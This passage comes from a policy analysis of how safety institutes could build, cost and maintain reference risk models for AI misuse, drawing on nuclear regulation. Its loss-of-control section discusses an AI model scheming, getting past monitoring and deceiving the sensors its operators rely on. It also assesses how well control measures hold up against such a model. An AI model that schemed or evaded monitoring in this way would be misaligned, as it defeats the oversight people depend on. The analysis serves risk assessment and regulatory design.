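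Krys agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach. SaferAI is working on adding other indicators, including cyber ranges (simulated networks for AI models to attack), transcripts and incident trackers.

The world outside the AI model also changes. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, now increasingly steals it without encrypting it. A risk model of Cl0p's attacks that required successful encryption would have become wrong even if AI had not changed.

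### Should experts estimate the total directly?

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, doubts that asking about separate factors is the right approach. In an online exchange with Krys in 2026, he proposed giving cybersecurity experts a description of a new AI model's abilities and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year.

Roger mainly argues that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out effects that could each change the total enormously. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. Attackers may run out of easy targets. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, though they may not be able to fix them in time. An expert who estimates the total can consider all of these effects, while a fixed formula includes only what the modeller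 put into it. Roger still wants experts to explain their reasoning, and to build models if that helps, so that others can check it.

Krys replied that SaferAI's experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. Experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, so if they estimated the total directly, they might each imagine a different attack. Estimating the factors separately also shows where the risk comes from and where the experts disagree. Krys accepted that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, but was not confident that direct estimates would capture the missing effects any better.

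Roger was unimpressed by the claim that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, and asking only about the factors hides this. Krys answered that the experts might still be picturing different scenarios. Krys also conceded that this variety could be useful, since averaging over many people's assumptions sometimes gives better forecasts, and that SaferAI had not tested whether it was.

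The formula can hide a disagreement, as Roger says, but an institute can easily look for one by also asking the same experts to estimate the total directly. If an expert's factors multiply to $12.9 million but the expert expects $40 million, the institute should ask what the formula leaves out.

Existing research gives some support to Krys. Krys cites a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking up a question improved the answers. Krys warns that these studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. In experiments reported in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), the forecasting researchers Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found that multiplying separate estimates improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, but often reduced it for others. Cybercrime losses are uncertain, but research on fixed quantities does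 not settle what happens when attackers and defenders react to each other, which is Roger's main concern.

Arithmetic also shows why neither method is always more accurate. Suppose that experts' estimates of each of four factors are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 5. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of 3 would be worse than the product in the first case and better in the second. The product can also be wrong even when every factor is right, if the formula leaves out something important.

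An experiment could settle much of the dispute. An institute would randomly divide a few dozen experts into two groups and ask both about quantities that will be countable within a year, such as the number of companies that ransomware gangs name on their websites. One group would estimate the totals, and the other would estimate the factors, which the organisers would then multiply.

Half of each group should see only benchmark scores, and the other half should see a full description of the latest AI models, because Roger thinks the advantage of direct estimates is clearest when experts know more than the scores. The experts who estimate totals should also describe the attacks they have in mind, to show whether they disagree about the risk or are imagining different scenarios. The experiment would have to cover several years and several kinds of crime, since one large police operation could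 shift all of a year's totals in the same direction.

Krys would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones, but SaferAI has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A safety institute should probably combine the two methods in this way. Even if direct estimates turn out to be more accurate, the institute would still need the separate factors to show a developer where its estimate differs from the institute's.

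### Biological attacks

Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts have no comparable database, so they must rely more on reasoning about attacks that have never happened. It recommends training these experts in calibration and including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, who can judge whether a scenario is realistic.

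Quantitative work on biological risk has covered only parts of the problem. Touzet and colleagues cite scenarios about creating biological threats from OpenAI (2024) and Righetti (2025), but say such published scenarios do not usually follow the whole path from the AI model to the harm. SaferAI is now applying its own method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Uplift trials can show how much AI helps with a step, but the absolute risk is much less certain. Suppose an analyst thinks that between 0.1 and 10 groups a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a 0.1 to 10 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks then ranges from one in 10,000 years to one a year.

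Waiting for incidents would hardly narrow this range. If the true rate is one attack in 100 years, the chance of a decade without an attack is 90 percent. If the rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 37 percent. Ten years without an attack would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. An institute could learn more by having experts predict the results of uplift trials before researchers run them. This would test the experts' judgement about individual steps, but not about how many people will attempt an attack.

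### Loss of control

Krys says SaferAI is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control, where an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) multiplies six conditional probabilities to estimate about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith called these estimates rough and unstable, and a reader objected that the figure implied 95 percent confidence that no such disaster would happen. The result is also sensitive to small changes, since lowering each probability by a tenth of its value would roughly halve it.

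More recently, researchers have tried to measure the components of the risk instead. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into an AI model's motives (including self-preservation and power-seeking), its ability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring, and splits these into 13 aspects to assess separately. Such measurements can show which of the three is the biggest problem in a given AI model. To turn them into a probability of harm, someone would also have to know how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in real use.

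Multiplying the parts is especially risky here. Suppose a company puts the chance that its AI model is scheming, or secretly working towards its own goals, at 10 percent. Its staff then test their monitoring on a model they have deliberately made to misbehave, and it gets past the monitoring 5 percent of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.5 percent.

Roger argues that this calculation is too optimistic. If the company's AI is scheming, it is probably more capable and more subtle than the staff thought. Something has also probably gone wrong in training without anyone noticing, and the same fault may have weakened the controls. If the controls would fail 30 percent of the time in that situation, the risk is 3 percent, six times the first estimate. Tests on a deliberately altered model cannot reveal this difference, because the staff know how they altered it.

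Roger expects safety decisions during very rapid AI progress to resemble wartime decisions more than nuclear risk assessments. On this view, a company's risk report should perhaps include less detail on how good its safeguards are and more on how often the company will be able to check its assumptions against reality before it is too late.

A qualitative method can still make an analysis more complete. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a technique from safety engineering for finding ways people can lose control of a system. For example, the operators might fail to use a kill switch, or the AI might deceive the sensors they rely on. An institute could use a list of such failures to check a developer's safety argument for gaps, without giving any of them a probability.

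### What limited accuracy still allows

Murray and colleagues think their results can help to set priorities, although the exact figures are too uncertain to base decisions on. Comparisons are often more reliable than totals because some errors cancel out. If the institute has underestimated the number of criminal groups by half, its estimate of the harm from every developer's AI is also too low by half, and the developers' ranking stays the same.

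The same applies to the factors within a model, if the differences between them are large. The order of the factors can also change as AI improves. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher-level permissions than moving through the network. The experts expected the opposite for attackers using AI from late 2025. This change would matter to a defender who had spent the whole budget on protecting permissions.

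Building the model also exposes hidden assumptions. Some of SaferAI's experts objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. That objection would not have come up if a developer had simply used the same benchmark to call its AI low risk.

An inaccurate model can also catch large errors. Suppose the institute thinks its estimate of $8.9 million in added harm could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the true value is probably between $1.8 million and $45 million. It could still confidently reject a developer's estimate of $100,000. A factor of five is not especially pessimistic, given that SaferAI's human experts and language model sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on the same scenario.

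A government could not use a reference model to certify that harm was below a limit unless the model's estimate was far below that limit. If the limit were $5 million and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the estimate would have to be $1 million or less. An estimate of $4 million would be under the limit, but the actual harm could still be $20 million.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five of the industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic risk estimates with fixed guarantees against the worst outcomes. A government could similarly require certain safeguards for the most dangerous AI models, whatever the calculated risk. But Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet offer guarantees as strong as those in other industries, because nobody understands well enough how today's AI models work internally.

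## What a reference model costs to keep, and the cheaper alternatives

In 2016 the NRC considered giving up SPAR. A committee of senior managers was worried about the models' annual cost and had staff compare keeping SPAR, running the licensees' own models, and accepting the licensees' results. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the comparison the following year.

The committee ruled out accepting licensees' results because the agency would have lost its independence. That left SPAR and the licensees' models, and two NRC offices had estimated the costs of both:

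| Source of the estimate | SPAR | Licensees' models |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor regulation office, fiscal 2019 | $5.4 million | $6.5–16.9 million |
| Reactor regulation office, fiscal 2025 | $4.5 million | $4.9–6.6 million |
| Research office | $3.0 million a year | $7.9 million to switch, then $3.2 million a year |

SPAR is cheaper in every row, even after the switch, so neither office had reason to think that switching would pay for itself. The reactor office probably expected SPAR to cost the same every year. Its figures for SPAR fall between 2019 and 2025, but it discounted future costs at 3 percent a year, which by itself turns $5.4 million into $4.5 million after six years. With about 70 plants to cover, the undiscounted cost is less than $80,000 a model.

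Running the licensees' models would have cost more because the NRC would have had to license several software packages and hire and train people to use them. The NRC had already concluded in a 2007 evaluation that the licensees' models were not standardised, did not support independent oversight, and would strain the agency's resources. Analysts would also have been unable to examine the same question quickly across many plants at once. Licensees worried that their proprietary methods might leak, but NRC managers did not consider this insurmountable, since their staff handle such material all the time.

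The Inspector General found these objections credible but criticised how the NRC had reached them. The reactor office never finished its analysis, and briefed the committee with the research office's simpler figures instead. It had not discussed its method with the research office, and some of its staff did not know the other estimate existed. Licensees would not share detailed costs, so the staff estimated their labour costs from public Department of Labor data. The Inspector General recommended that the NRC write down a formal position with costs that others could verify, so that it would not have to repeat the work if asked again. Managers agreed, although some thought a 2007 letter already served this purpose. In practice, the NRC has kept SPAR.

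### The price of a model for AI

Expert elicitation is surprisingly cheap. SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on the one scenario that its human experts estimated. With nine experts, that is little more than $1,000 each for 50 sets of estimates and a workshop, so the $10,000 probably excludes SaferAI's staff time.

MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the EU's contracts total €9 million. That averages €1.5 million for each of the six lots, or about €500,000 a year per lot if all of them last three years. But the AI Office's own staff will also have to supervise the contractors and use the results, and a contract price can leave out much of the full cost. The NRC's agreements with the Idaho laboratory had a ceiling of about $11.1 million for almost eight years, or $1.4 million a year, which is roughly a quarter of what the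 reactor office thought SPAR cost.

Tests of AI models cost more than experts, because someone has to build them. UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Using it costs far less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to break into the network, so a dozen attempts cost around $2,000.

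To estimate a rough budget from these figures, suppose that an institute keeps models of 20 misuse scenarios and that each staff member costs $250,000 a year, including overheads.

| Item | First build | Upkeep per year | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modellers, specialists and engineers | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | 12 people for a year, then 8 |
| Expert elicitation | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | Two panels per scenario at SaferAI's price; half the scenarios each year after that |
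| Building new tests | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | Three a year, each taking five people five months |
| Running the tests | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | 16 AI models a year at $25,000 each |
| Secure computing | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | A small isolated system |
| Outside review | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | Slightly more than one person-year |
| Total | $6.7 million | $5.0 million | |

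Upkeep costs about as much as SPAR but covers 20 scenarios instead of 70 plants, so each model costs about three times as much. The staffing and security figures are guesses, and biological specialists with security clearances might charge far more than SaferAI's experts did. Still, unless the budget is far off, upkeep overtakes the cost of the first build within two years, and experts account for only 4 percent of upkeep. New tests account for almost a third. If each test stayed useful for two years instead of one, upkeep would fall to $4.2 million, and if each lasted six months, it would rise to $6.6 million.

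Upkeep of $5 million would take half of the American centre's $10 million allocation, but around 6 percent of the British institute's funding, which is about eight times as large.

### How quickly the model goes out of date

UK AISI measures AI progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

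The institute does not appear to have published a newer doubling time, and this set of tests may no longer support one. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The institute got these results with a tight limit on how much text a model could process per task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a trend. Other groups' estimates are similar to the one from February. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

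An eight-week elicitation is short compared with any of these figures. While the experts are working, the length of the tasks that AI can do grows by about 31 percent if it doubles every 4.7 months, and by about 17 percent if it doubles every eight months. The experts' curves also stay usable when a new AI model comes out, as long as its score falls within the range they cover.

Problems start when AI models can do more than the hardest task on the curve. Suppose an institute drew its curves in November 2025, and their hardest task was four times as long as the best AI could manage. If the length of task AI can manage doubled every eight months, AI would reach the top of the curve after 16 months, in March 2027. If it doubled every 4.7 months, AI would get there in August 2026. An institute that had planned its next round of tests around the slower rate would have been seven months late if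 the faster one held, and the models that beat both trends would have made it later still.

Zero Energy became too easy even sooner. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run the first time the institute used it, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into a real company. But like a saturated benchmark, the range can't distinguish these models from a stronger one, which would also succeed every time.

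An institute can get more use out of such a test by recording how long an AI model takes to solve it and at what cost. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An institute that recorded only success or failure would have put the two models at the same point on its curve.

Other British and allied agencies have also started to doubt old risk assessments. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date (fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*), and SaferAI's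 nine models are from 2025.

### Updating only what has changed

An institute can avoid rebuilding everything each time, because the parts of a reference model age at different speeds:

| Part of the model | When to update it | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of an AI model | With each new AI model or new version | One or two weeks |
| What attackers can do with open-weight models | Every quarter | One or two weeks |
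| Number of criminals, defences and losses | Every year | Several weeks |
| List of scenarios | Every year, and after any serious incident that fits none of them | Several weeks |
| Curves that turn scores into risk factors | When the best AI models solve nearly all the tasks | Eight weeks for the experts, after months of building tests |

The open-weight row is easy to neglect because it can change a developer's estimate even when the developer has done nothing. AISI found that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In the invented ransomware scenario, a new AI model stops adding harm once criminals can download an equally capable one, although total harm stays at $12.9 million a year. The government's and the developer's estimates of added harm therefore both need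 a date.

Language models could update the estimates between full elicitations. This would save little money, since experts are a small part of the budget, but it could save most of the eight weeks. SaferAI's language model estimated much lower totals than the human experts did, so an institute should use it to estimate changes and rely on the experts for the level. Suppose the experts' last estimate was $12.9 million and the language model gave $3 million for the same questions. If it now gives $4.5 million, the institute could raise the experts' figure by the same 50 percent, to $19.4 million, until it can ask them again. The institute would have to keep using the same version of the language model, or rerun the old questions on the new version, because otherwise a change of estimator could look like a change in risk. The method also assumes that the language model's estimates stay the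 same percentage below the experts' as AI improves, which the institute could check each year with one human panel.

An institute should also set rules in advance for when to update its reference model, because deciding case by case makes it easier to put off an awkward update until after a product launch. It might commit to redrawing a curve once an AI model solves 80 percent of the tasks the curve is based on. The rule should apply to new versions of existing AI models as well as to new products. A later version of Mythos Preview did better in UK AISI's tests than the version the institute tested first, and it was the first AI model to complete both of the cyber ranges the institute had at the time.

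A rule based on scores can still miss a sudden jump. On Zero Energy, the institute saw one model that always failed and two that always succeeded, with no intermediate results that could have given warning. So a reference result should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless someone renews it. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to about 2.4 times its starting value in six months.

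### What the alternatives would cost

A government that does not want to spend $5 million a year has four main alternatives. The costs below are based on the same $250,000 per staff member.

| Option | Assumptions | Cost to each institute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full reference model | As in the budget above | $5.0 million |
| Generic model | Five scenarios, four staff, one new test a year, $150,000 for experts and test runs | $1.7 million |
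| Model shared between governments | Three institutes split the cost of a full model, and each keeps three staff of its own | $2.4 million |
| Running developers' models | Two analysts for each of four developers | $2.0 million |
| Review without a model | Two reviews a year of each of four developers, at half a person-year per review | $1.0 million |

### A generic model

Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, built a generic model before it built one of a particular plant. It worked with the Technical University of Madrid to model a typical Westinghouse reactor with three cooling loops, a design several Spanish plants use. *Standardized Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (Meléndez, Sánchez-Perea and colleagues, 2022) explains that the regulator wanted its own model because a licensee's model contains too many assumptions for an outsider to track, even after peer review.

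The team compared the trees in the Spanish licensees' models with those in the NRC's. Where they differed, CSN specialists chose one standard treatment. Failure rates came mainly from published NRC data. The finished model had 14 event trees, 18 plant systems and 1,381 basic events, and it gave a core damage frequency of 1.29e-5 a year, or about once in 78,000 years.

The team then adapted the model to one Spanish plant. Herrero-Otero, Meléndez and colleagues (2022), in *Application Of The Generic And Specific SPAR-CSN Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, ran both versions on two real events to estimate the chance that each event would have led to core damage:

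| Event | Generic model | Plant-specific model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power after an earthquake | 1.66e-4 | 3.32e-4 | 2.0 |
| Reactor shutdown with a failed cooling pump | 1.22e-5 | 3.06e-5 | 2.5 |

The generic model gave the lower figure both times. In the first case, it left out the failure of room coolers. In the second, it assigned a lower probability to operators making another mistake after the first. A model that omits ways of failing will usually underestimate the risk, although people often assume that simpler models are more cautious.

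The generic model worked well enough for screening. Under the thresholds of the NRC's precursor programme, both it and the plant-specific model would have classed the earthquake as an important precursor and the pump failure as an ordinary one. The generic model also came closer to the NRC's estimate for the earthquake (2.0e-4). The earthquake had affected an American plant, North Anna in Virginia, but the plant-specific model described a different plant, so some of its detail did not apply.

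A generic risk model would estimate the harm from an AI such as the best publicly available one, without including any one developer's safeguards or user numbers. It needs no confidential data, so the institute could publish all of it and let anyone look for mistakes. A generic model suits an institute with little money or access, particularly while the leading developers' models have similar capabilities. It could not detect a fault at a single company, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier. An institute could add more specific detail later, as the CSN did, but would then have to avoid applying one company's details to another.

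### A model shared between governments

The best argument for sharing is that institutes working separately would repeat much of the same work. Criminals attack across borders, the same AI products are sold in most countries, and few people can build these models. Most of the cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached did not take part, so three institutes with separate panels would probably ask many of the same people.

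The drawback of sharing one reference model is that a mistake in it would affect every government, and there would be no second model to check it against. Sharing also requires agreements about secret data that will last even if one of the governments becomes less willing to cooperate. The White House's request in September 2026 to keep new AI models from British testers suggests that a joint British and American model could be vulnerable to such a change.

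Governments could get most of the benefit by sharing only parts of the model. The CSN did this without any joint institution when it used the NRC's published failure rates and the NRC's method for estimating human error. Safety institutes could share the scenarios, definitions, crime statistics and tests, which are expensive to produce, and each run its own expert panels. Separate panels would add little cost, since elicitation accounts for only $0.2 million of the $5 million, and they would keep the institutes independent where judgement matters most. Errors in the shared tests would still affect every institute's estimates.

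### Running the developer's model with changed inputs

The NRC's study suggests that borrowing the company's model saves nothing, but two of its reasons are weaker for AI. The NRC would have had to learn roughly 70 models, while a safety institute would need to learn only a handful. The licensees had also chosen their software long before anyone thought of sharing it, whereas AI developers have hardly started choosing theirs, so a regulator could still prescribe a common format.

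The developer also knows most about its own safeguards and users. An institute with a working copy of the developer's risk model could replace a doubtful input and see the effect the same day. For example, it could check whether a "low" rating depends on the assumption that only 5 percent of attackers get past the safeguards.

Developers have not yet shown that they have such models. This option would become realistic if a law required them to build one and hand it over. The EU is closest to this, since signatories of its code of practice have to model their risks, though not in any particular format. Even with such a law, the institute would inherit the developer's omissions. The nuclear industry preferred to give the NRC only its results, which the agency refused to use without independent verification. AI developers might well prefer the same.

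### Review without a model

METR's work at Anthropic is the best argument for doing without a reference model. Its assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving took roughly half a person-year, or about $130,000 at $250,000 per person-year. METR also found the understatement in Anthropic's August report without a risk model of its own.

Review makes most sense when a developer describes a risk without numbers, when the risk is far from any limit, or when nobody can defend a numerical estimate, as with loss of control. It is less useful when the risk is close to a limit. A reviewer can object that a developer has no evidence for its estimate of $2.9 million in added harm, but can't say whether $7.2 million would be more accurate.

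A government on a small budget could start with reviews of every developer and a generic model of a few cyberattacks, for about $2.7 million a year. The full reference model would cost another $2.3 million a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many decisions it would change. In the invented ransomware scenario, safeguards that keep out three quarters of attackers prevent up to $6.7 million of harm a year. If the full model led to one such correction every three years that the cheaper methods would have missed, it would roughly pay for itself, before the cost of the safeguards. A biological attack could do so much more damage that even a small chance of a better decision might justify the expense, but a reference model of such attacks would be much less accurate.

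### The institute's own independence

When the NRC rejected its licensees' results, it was protecting its independence from industry. Safety institutes also have to worry about their own governments.

The American centre shows how quickly this can become a problem. Its director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director (ABC News). According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the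 centre. The request that staff report informally to a White House office, which became public in November, fits this pattern.

Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and it has little of either. A White House connection might also help a modeller get test results from the NSA. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Closeness to the White House would probably improve a reference model's inputs but make its published results harder to believe.

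An official who wanted a different answer could get one with a small change. In the earlier dispute, the institute's final estimate of added harm was $7.2 million and the limit was $5 million. Lowering any one of the four risk factors by a fifth would bring the estimate just under the limit. Experts' ranges are usually much wider than that, so each new value would look reasonable on its own.

The British and European bodies are not independent of their governments either. The UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the EU AI Office is part of the Commission. Neither body seems to have had the American centre's troubles, but a minister or commissioner could put similar pressure on it.

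The NRC's routines offer some protection. If the institute keeps one version of record and logs each change with a date, a name and a reason, nobody can quietly lower a factor by a fifth. Fixed rules for updates prevent officials from making them when it is convenient. An outside laboratory can hold the model, as the Idaho laboratory does for the NRC, and an auditor can inspect the log. The NRC's Inspector General published a critical account of how the agency had compared its options, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could do the same for the American centre.

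These measures work best when outsiders can rerun the calculation, so the American centre, in its current form, would do better to publish a generic model based on public data than to keep a confidential one. A detailed model of biological attacks can't be published because it would help an attacker, so the public would have to trust the institution that keeps it. A government should therefore decide who can overrule the analysts before it pays for such a model.
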